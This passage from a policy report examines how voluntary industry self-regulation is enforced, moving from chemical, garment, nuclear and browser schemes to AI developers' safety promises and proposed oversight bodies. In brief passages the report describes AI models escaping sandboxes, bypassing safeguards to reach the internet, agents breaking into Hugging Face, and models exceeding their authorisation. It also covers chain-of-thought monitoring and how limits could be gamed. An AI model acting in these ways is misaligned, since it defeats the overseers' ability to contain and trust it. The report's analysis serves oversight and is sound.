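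The change allowed economists to test the second of these largely on its own. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants. They found no statistically discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

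Certification may have had a modest benefit that is hard to see in data this noisy. But the enforcement condition suggests that any benefit would be small. Outside certification raises p, the chance of detection, which hardly matters when L, the loss that follows detection, is close to zero. An auditor who checks that a company has a management system may not even raise p much, because the company can have the right procedures and still pollute.

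### Bangladesh: a contract that unions could enforce

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Inspectors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building, but they checked labour conditions rather than structural safety.

Within weeks, brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, most of them European. They agreed to pay for independent inspections of their suppliers, publish the findings, and make sure factories could afford the repairs. If a factory refused to make the repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it.

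That last promise deals with a problem that merchants faced when they boycotted a medieval town. A brand that keeps buying from an unsafe factory after the others have left can get a very good price. Suppose the factory needs $400,000 of repairs and earns $150,000 a year from each of four brands. If one brand leaves, the owner may well look for another customer instead of making the repairs. If all four leave and 200 other brands are barred from replacing them, he loses $600,000 a year, which is more than the repairs would cost.

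The brands also faced enforcement. A union could take a complaint against a brand to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization, and then to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. The unions had a strong reason to complain because their members worked in the buildings.

The Accord's engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards. In the first round, at about 1,100 factories, they found over 80,000 problems, including exits that workers could not open and floors carrying too much weight. By the time the first agreement expired in 2018, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards from the initial inspections, by the Accord's own count. Most factories were behind schedule, however, and only a minority had finished all their repairs.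 The Accord also barred its member brands from buying from factories that would not cooperate. Its count measures repairs rather than lives saved, and other changes after Rana Plaza, including a rival scheme led by Walmart and Gap, may also have improved safety.

In 2016 the two union federations tested the arbitration clause by bringing cases against two brands, whose names have never been made public. The federations argued that the brands had not made their suppliers carry out repairs on time and had not helped to make those repairs affordable. The brands said the cases could not go ahead, but in September 2017 the tribunal, sitting under the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, ruled that they could. Both brands then settled. The terms of the first settlement, in December 2017, are secret. In the second, a month later, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million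 went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund for workers.

The tribunal therefore never decided whether the brands had broken their promises. But both settled after losing their argument that the case could not be heard, which suggests they took the possibility of an enforceable award seriously. The confidentiality limited what other brands could learn. It also spared the two companies the loss of reputation that does much to enforce the rules in the diamond trade.

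The Accord could not compel companies to join, and Walmart and Gap declined, citing the legal liability. It also faced opposition in Bangladesh, where factory owners and the government resented foreign inspectors. A court case threatened to close the Accord's local office, and in 2020 a new council that includes factory owners took over the inspections. This opposition showed the importance of Ostrom's seventh principle, that the state should accept the users' rules.

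### Browsers: a penalty that arrives by software update

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. The bank gets a digital certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks who controls the site. The browser accepts the certificate only if the authority is on a list that comes with the browser or operating system. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, control the most important lists.

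If a certificate authority is careless, a criminal can get a false certificate and impersonate any site. The authorities and browser makers therefore vote on common rules, and outside auditors check that the authorities follow them. The main browsers also accept new certificates only if the authorities have entered them in public logs, where anyone can look for mistakes.

In 2015 Google noticed in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's own sites without permission. Symantec said its staff had been running tests. An independent researcher found more improper certificates in January 2017, and that March Google said the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called this exaggerated, but by the end of 2018 Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's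 old system. Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017.

Entrust had issued thousands of certificates with technical errors and was slow to cancel them, partly because its customers found replacement inconvenient. In June 2024 Google said that Entrust had failed for years to keep its promises to improve, and that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn. Mozilla and Apple followed. In early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

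Neither certificate authority could escape the penalty, because a website cannot make its visitors change browsers. If Chrome alone rejects a certificate, most visitors see a full-page warning, and the certificate is useless to a bank or shop even if every other browser accepts it. Google therefore did not need other browser makers to join in. Because the site's owner can buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere within hours, Google loses very little by punishing an authority, while the authority loses nearly all its income from public certificates.

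The penalty's weakness is that it harms bystanders. Removing Symantec overnight would have broken a large share of the secure web, so Google phased the removal in over more than a year. Even then, Mozilla postponed its final step because over 1 per cent of the million most popular websites had not switched. With Entrust, the browser makers rejected only new certificates, which spared customers but gave Entrust months to prepare. Google also has an obvious conflict of interest, since it runs its own certificate authority while writing the rules for its competitors, judging whether they have broken them and enforcing the penalties.

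### What the stronger schemes had in common

INPO, the Accord and the browser lists could all lead to a loss that the offender could not avoid. A utility cannot move a reactor abroad when the NRC closes it. A brand that signed the Accord could not ignore an arbitration award that courts in its home country would enforce. Members of Responsible Care faced no such loss, and adding outside certification did not noticeably help.

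Outside inspection still matters, because someone has to establish that a breach occurred before it can be punished. The inspector's independence from the company being inspected seems to be the important thing. INPO's inspectors work for the industry as a whole, and the other utilities stand to lose if a bad plant gets a good rating. This arrangement falls short of full independence, but it is better than Responsible Care's self-assessments.

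A private body needs a backstop only when it cannot carry out the penalty itself. INPO needed the NRC, and the Accord needed courts to enforce brands' commitments. Browser makers need neither because they control the software. Summarising Rees's explanation of INPO's success, King and Lenox call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add two further conditions: INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation reduced competition between the utilities.

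The evidence for Responsible Care's failure on pollution is stronger than the evidence for the apparent success of INPO and the Accord. Economists found that failure by comparing Responsible Care's members with hundreds of companies outside it. The evidence for INPO comes from interviews and industry trends, with no comparable control group, and the evidence for the Accord comes largely from its own records. A scheme that every frontier developer joined at once would also be hard to evaluate, because there would be no outside developers to compare with its members. It would be sensible for its founders to record incidents and test results for some time before the rules take effect, to provide at least a baseline.

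### Copying the nuclear institute

People have recommended INPO as a model for other industries. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered proposing a similar body for offshore drilling, and the commission's co-chairman said such a body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The commission's final report warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety under the institute in 2011.

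In October 2026 Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, argued in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the leading AI companies are hostages of one another, as the nuclear utilities were. American public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, after a failure at one site. He proposes that developers evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information securely, agree on capabilities that nobody should build, and let independent auditors check compliance, with the state in the background as enforcer. He mentions that Demis Hassabis has suggested a body modelled on Wall Street's self-regulator. Others draw on the insurance side of the nuclear model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a specialised insurer for the major developers,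 ideally a mutual.

Bhardwaj admits that the comparison has limits, because inspectors can count nuclear material more easily than algorithms and a power station is harder to hide than a model's files. He accepts that companies might use safety as a cover for protecting incumbents, slowing rivals or fending off binding rules. He concludes from nuclear history that private coordination works only inside a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority.

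By that test, American developers are building the private half of the arrangement but have very little of the public half. No federal agency licenses frontier models or can close a laboratory the way the NRC closed Peach Bottom. An AI institute might still be useful without such an agency, as Responsible Care seems to have been in reducing accidents. It could spread good practice that developers already want to follow, but it would have much less influence over a company that, like Philadelphia Electric, did not want to change.

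Competition is another obstacle, and Bhardwaj gives it less attention. When INPO reviewed Philadelphia Electric's management in October 1987, two executives from other utilities went along as advisers. The utility risked little by letting them in, since electricity companies then mostly served separate territories and could not take one another's customers. If OpenAI let Anthropic's engineers conduct a similar review, it would be showing its methods to a competitor. Developers could send independent evaluators instead, but INPO's visits were persuasive partly because the criticism came from people who ran the same kind of plant.

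## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept to it?

AI developers have made joint safety promises since July 2023, most of which resemble Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute because the companies judged their own compliance and faced few consequences for breaking them. Outsiders can now penalise some breaches, mainly under laws against misleading people.

| Promise | Who could penalise a breach |
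|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Consumer-protection regulators, if a company misled the public |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Fellow members, informally |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody |
| Companies' own safety frameworks, from 2023 | Nobody at first; California's attorney general since January 2026 |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Regulators and private plaintiffs, if a company misled the public or investors |
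| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait, 2026 | Investors and their regulator, for what the company told them |

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other four commitments covered labelling AI-generated content, reporting what models can and cannot do, studying risks to society, and using AI on major social problems. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

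*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on each commitment, using their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a careful company from a careless one. According to the study, the main design flaw was that the government created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them. Much of the wording was also too vague to make clear what a company had to do.

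A later scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta each got a D. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its index grades safety practices in general rather than whether companies kept particular promises.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on paper. Sixteen companies, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed them at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

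Most of the leading American developers published a framework by the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework that August. It faced no penalty for being late, and it is unclear who could have imposed one.

A dispute over Google showed that nobody had the job of judging breaches either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute went no further, because the commitments had created no tribunal and the British government had no power to rule on them.

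### What the Frontier Model Forum requires

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds safety research and publishes advice on good practice. It admits only companies that develop frontier models and can show a commitment to safety.

The most specific obligation of the Forum's members is to one another. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all of them had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. If a member receives information but doesn't share any, the others may stop sharing with it, which is a kind of penalty. But the Forum has no inspectors and, unlike the nuclear institute, doesn't rate its members in front of their rivals.

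The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study of the White House commitments, each at least 60 per cent. Membership may have helped, since companies that regularly discuss good practice are more likely to adopt it. But the members are also large companies whose policy staff write the kind of document that earns points, so they might have scored just as well without joining. One set of scores for 16 companies is too little data to separate these effects.

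### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer must add stronger safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, so for two years only the company that made these promises could enforce them. A California law, SB 53, changed that when it took effect in January 2026. The largest frontier developers must now publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That penalty is small for companies of this size, but a court finding that a developer broke its own safety rules would embarrass it.

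The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation under the law against OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act independently over long periods. Vague wording can thus give a company a defense even when the law requires it to follow its framework.

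The law may also encourage a company to promise less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document to comply with the law and use another in practice. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google if they chose to.

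In July 2023 OpenAI said that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to that share. Although the promise included a figure, outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping it, because the company did not publish how it divided its computing power.

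### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2025, companies have also made some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

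That last condition sets a minimum, but the minimum depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose OpenAI tests a dangerous model for eight weeks and a rival releases a similar one after two. OpenAI could cut its testing to three weeks and still be the more careful of the two. If the rival then cut its testing to one week, OpenAI could cut its own to two. Each cut might add little to the overall risk, given what the rival had already released.

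Google DeepMind describes some of the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its 2023 policy committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy took effect and dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

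This is a serious argument, and it applies to anyone who follows a safety rule alone. But the new condition will seldom be met. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

A conditional promise can support cooperation if it works as a threat. Each company stays careful because it knows that the others will stop being careful if it cheats. But a developer has to know what its rivals are doing before it can respond. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A developer in that position may relax its rules because of a rumour, or keep them long after everyone else has dropped theirs.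 Relaxing the rules also mostly harms the wrong people, because the public bears more of the added risk than the rival that cut corners.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. One of the document's two pages is for signatures.

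Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things.
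4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they are committed to these controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

There is no penalty for breaching any of the four duties. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its auditors and, to a large extent, what they look for. Outside certification made no measurable difference to Responsible Care.

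General law may fill part of the gap. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for unfair or deceptive practices if it broke its promises. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, could act against a listed company if its departure from the accord amounted to a material misrepresentation. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia are listed, as Anthropic has been since 19 November.

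The misrepresentation claim depends on what a company told people. A developer that announced it would not hire an auditor would break the accord, but it would be hard to show that it had misled investors. It would also be hard to pursue a developer that hired a lenient auditor and published a favorable report. Words such as "robust" make the claim harder to prove, because a company can nearly always find some sense in which they are true.

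Arnold & Porter expects the accord to spread indirectly. Customers and government buyers may copy its terms into contracts, insurers may ask about them, and courts may treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. These effects could reach companies that never signed. They could also matter more than the accord itself, because companies could lose contracts, a penalty the accord does not provide.

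The companies took some time to set dates. Within a week of the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies to discuss carrying out the accord. Reuters reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by then.

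These dates make at least some breaches easy to see, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the White House statement left open how demanding the minimum standards will be.

### Slowing down alone

While these joint promises took shape, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work, starting with OpenAI. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where engineers test it. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a step it said came "at a real competitive cost". Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links the September pause to an internal model that had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet.

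The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and another break-in would have brought lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product. OpenAI may have had almost nothing to gain by carrying on, so the pauses are weak evidence of how it would behave if a risky project also looked profitable.

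Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights, the area where companies had scored worst a year earlier. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters that few people can access. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

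Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial. For a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, finds a much smaller safety benefit. He works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI could take over AI research. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

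In the same forecasting model, the 14-day wait before a new AI model is allowed to help improve its successors causes a longer delay. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Lifland stresses that such results are very uncertain, and he favours a much longer pause. Still, the comparison suggests that the step that attracted the headlines may matter less than the 14-day wait, which Anthropic describes as an experiment.

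Outsiders cannot confirm either step. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably say so.

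The one piece of better evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before listing its shares, in which it said it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement there could bring legal liability, even Tech Trenches, which scorns the announcement, accepts that the company moved something. Securities law thus gave a voluntary safety measure modest support, although investors can sue only over what Anthropic told them, not over a decision to start training early.

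The other developers did less, or at least announced less. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, although he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. Musk endorsed Amodei's call and signed the accord, but neither step delayed xAI's development.

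### Does restraint spread?

Amodei calls his case for acting first the "race to the top". When one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, he argues, its rivals copy it because they compete for the same recruits, customers and press coverage. He adds that published safety techniques spread in the same way, since any company can adopt them. He admits that a company has more influence on its rivals if it leads the field, but that staying in the lead also speeds everyone up.

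Some safety commitments have spread from one developer to others. The number of companies with safety frameworks rose from one to three in eight months, and 16 companies then committed to them in Seoul. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI soon did the same. By the end of the month, six companies had accepted outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord.

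But the practices changed as they spread. The main point of Amodei's proposal was to give auditors lasting, employee-like access, which the accord does not require. Mowshowitz reports that even the companies that promised such access have not fully given it, because evaluators are expensive to accommodate and the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks that Anthropic's "top" is far too low. If so, a race towards it does too little good to justify the accompanying race to build more powerful models.

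One company's retreat from a promise can also encourage others to retreat. OpenAI wrote its escape clause in 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A company deciding whether to keep a burdensome promise can see that two leading rivals have weakened theirs.

The less flattering reading is that developers restrain themselves only when they lose little by it. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, with new models on 22 September and 9 November, the second ten days before its shares began trading. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

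The delay may also have had little competitive effect because, as one LessWrong commenter noted, OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. The commenter suggested that Chinese developers were falling further behind. The commenter also regards Anthropic's position as rational, since a company that thinks others would build AI less safely should want everyone to slow down but should not fall far behind by slowing down alone.

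Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model doesn't fit that reading. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic gave up more around the time it dropped its pledge to pause than it did in November, and its written commitments were a poor guide to its behaviour in either direction. But the size of the lead is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company had commercial reasons to want a dangerous model under control before selling it widely.

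The record suggests that developers readily follow each other's example on practices that require little sacrifice or that recruits and customers can see, such as publishing a framework or giving an evaluator access. There is much less evidence that they do so when it means accepting delays. Other developers have had little time to copy the 14-day wait, and a rival that did so would be trusting Anthropic to keep its promise without being able to check. Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if its security is not good enough by January. Its decision will be more informative if a competitor has just released a better model.

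## What enforcement bodies have been proposed for AI developers?

Anthropic alone decides when to end its training delay. Researchers, executives and legislators have proposed several ways to give outsiders a say in such decisions. Some proposals would have rivals hold one another to a common rule, while others would have a standards body, a licensed inspector or an insurer enforce it.

### Coordinated pausing

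Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, asked what a developer should do when tests show that its model has a dangerous ability. A developer that stops work alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so it has a reason to carry on, or to avoid testing too closely. Alaga and Schuett proposed that the rivals should stop as well. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
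2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A finds that its new model can break into a power company's network without human help. A stops training the model and tells developers B and C, which keep selling their existing products but stop training models that might soon have the same ability. All three resume training once they can show that their safeguards reliably block such attacks.

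A loses much less if B and C pause too than if it stops alone. If A is three months ahead of B and pauses alone for two months, its lead shrinks to one month, but if B also pauses, A keeps its whole lead. B and C each lose two months because of a model they did not build. They might still accept the arrangement, because each expects to build a similar model soon and will then need the same safeguards.

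Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and one that carries on faces only public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance which results require a pause. If they put this in a binding contract, a developer that carried on would owe the others the damages set in the contract. The third adds a single auditor who tests every participant's models, and all participants pause if any model fails. In the fourth, a law requires the tests and the pauses, and the state punishes breaches.

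OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came closest to the voluntary version, but no agreement required Anthropic or Google to stop similar work at the same time. A contract could have done so if it defined a failed test broadly enough to include agents escaping during an evaluation.

The scheme relies on test results that developers have good reason to hide. A developer can test late, choose easy tests, or play down an alarming result. If a two-month pause would cost the developer $200 million and an auditor would uncover half of all hidden failures, the contract would need a penalty of more than $400 million to make hiding a failure unprofitable.

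If all the developers pause when one reports a failure, the one that reports it doesn't give up its lead, so it has less reason to hide the failure. A shared auditor would help more, because it could give every developer the same tests and choose when to run them. But the developers would still have to agree on a threshold for resuming, and the one losing most from the pause would press for a low one. They would do better to settle the threshold before anyone knows whose model will fail first.

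Alaga and Schuett conclude that coordinated pausing is promising but faces practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

### OpenAI's shared limits

Coordinated pausing starts only after a developer has built a model that fails a test. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit that developers could reach before they knew what their next models could do. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

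As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the right token rose from about 37 per cent to at least 45 per cent.

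Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a score of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and to promise not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI systems. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

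A cap on computing power would be easier to understand than a limit on perplexity, but it would become looser over time. If a new training method halves the computing power needed for a given ability, a developer can build a more capable model under the same cap. A limit on perplexity would not loosen this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason. The METR member is not sure, however, that perplexity is the right measure.

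Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. The most serious for enforcement is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the perplexity limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Pachocki would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", and the other measurements would have to detect the added capability.

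Developers' scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as one token, it scores 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens, the same total is averaged over both, so it scores 0.69 and looks far more advanced, although the two models predict equally well.

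Scoring by the character instead of the token would remove that distortion, and all developers would also have to use the same test text. But a developer could then improve its model's score by training on that text, or worsen the score on purpose to stay within the limit. An independent party would have to keep the text secret and run the test.

Altman backed the idea and suggested that a discussion of perplexity could help developers carry out the White House Accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. On 30 November he and Brockman went further in OpenAI's essay on human control and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Pachocki had set no first limit or date, and the later essay named no threshold, judge or penalty, so OpenAI has so far proposed only part of a rule and no body to enforce it.

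Amodei wants the law to connect capabilities with safeguards. As InfoCom describes his fifth principle, the law could stop a developer from training or using a model if its abilities had passed certain limits but its safety had not improved to match.

### FINRA, the model for a standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might eventually measure whether developers stay within a shared limit. Demis Hassabis proposed the idea in July 2026, calling for an American-led standards body for frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process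 was shown to work.

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run or industry-funded body that writes rules for its members and disciplines them. Such bodies often operate under a government agency, in FINRA's case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

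Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. Its staff inspect members' books and watch trading for signs of fraud. A panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, decides contested disciplinary cases. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Firms pay because FINRA can expel them, and an expelled firm cannot legally do most brokerage business. FINRA can also bar a person from working for any member.

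The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without government review. If the United States made AI developers join a private enforcement body, a court might well require similar review.

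A voluntary AI body would lack most of what makes FINRA effective:

| Feature | FINRA | A voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it | Developers choose whether to join |
| Fines | Members must pay or risk expulsion | Only members that had agreed to fines would owe them |
| Expulsion | Ends most of a firm's brokerage business | Leaves a developer free to train and sell models |
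| Supervision | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None, unless a government agrees to provide it |

Even FINRA's powers do not keep every offender out of the industry. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found work in the industry again within a year. Member firms therefore undid much of each other's discipline by hiring the offenders.

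### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House had told the companies to find industry consensus before the government became involved. The Information reported that by late September they planned to start without the government.

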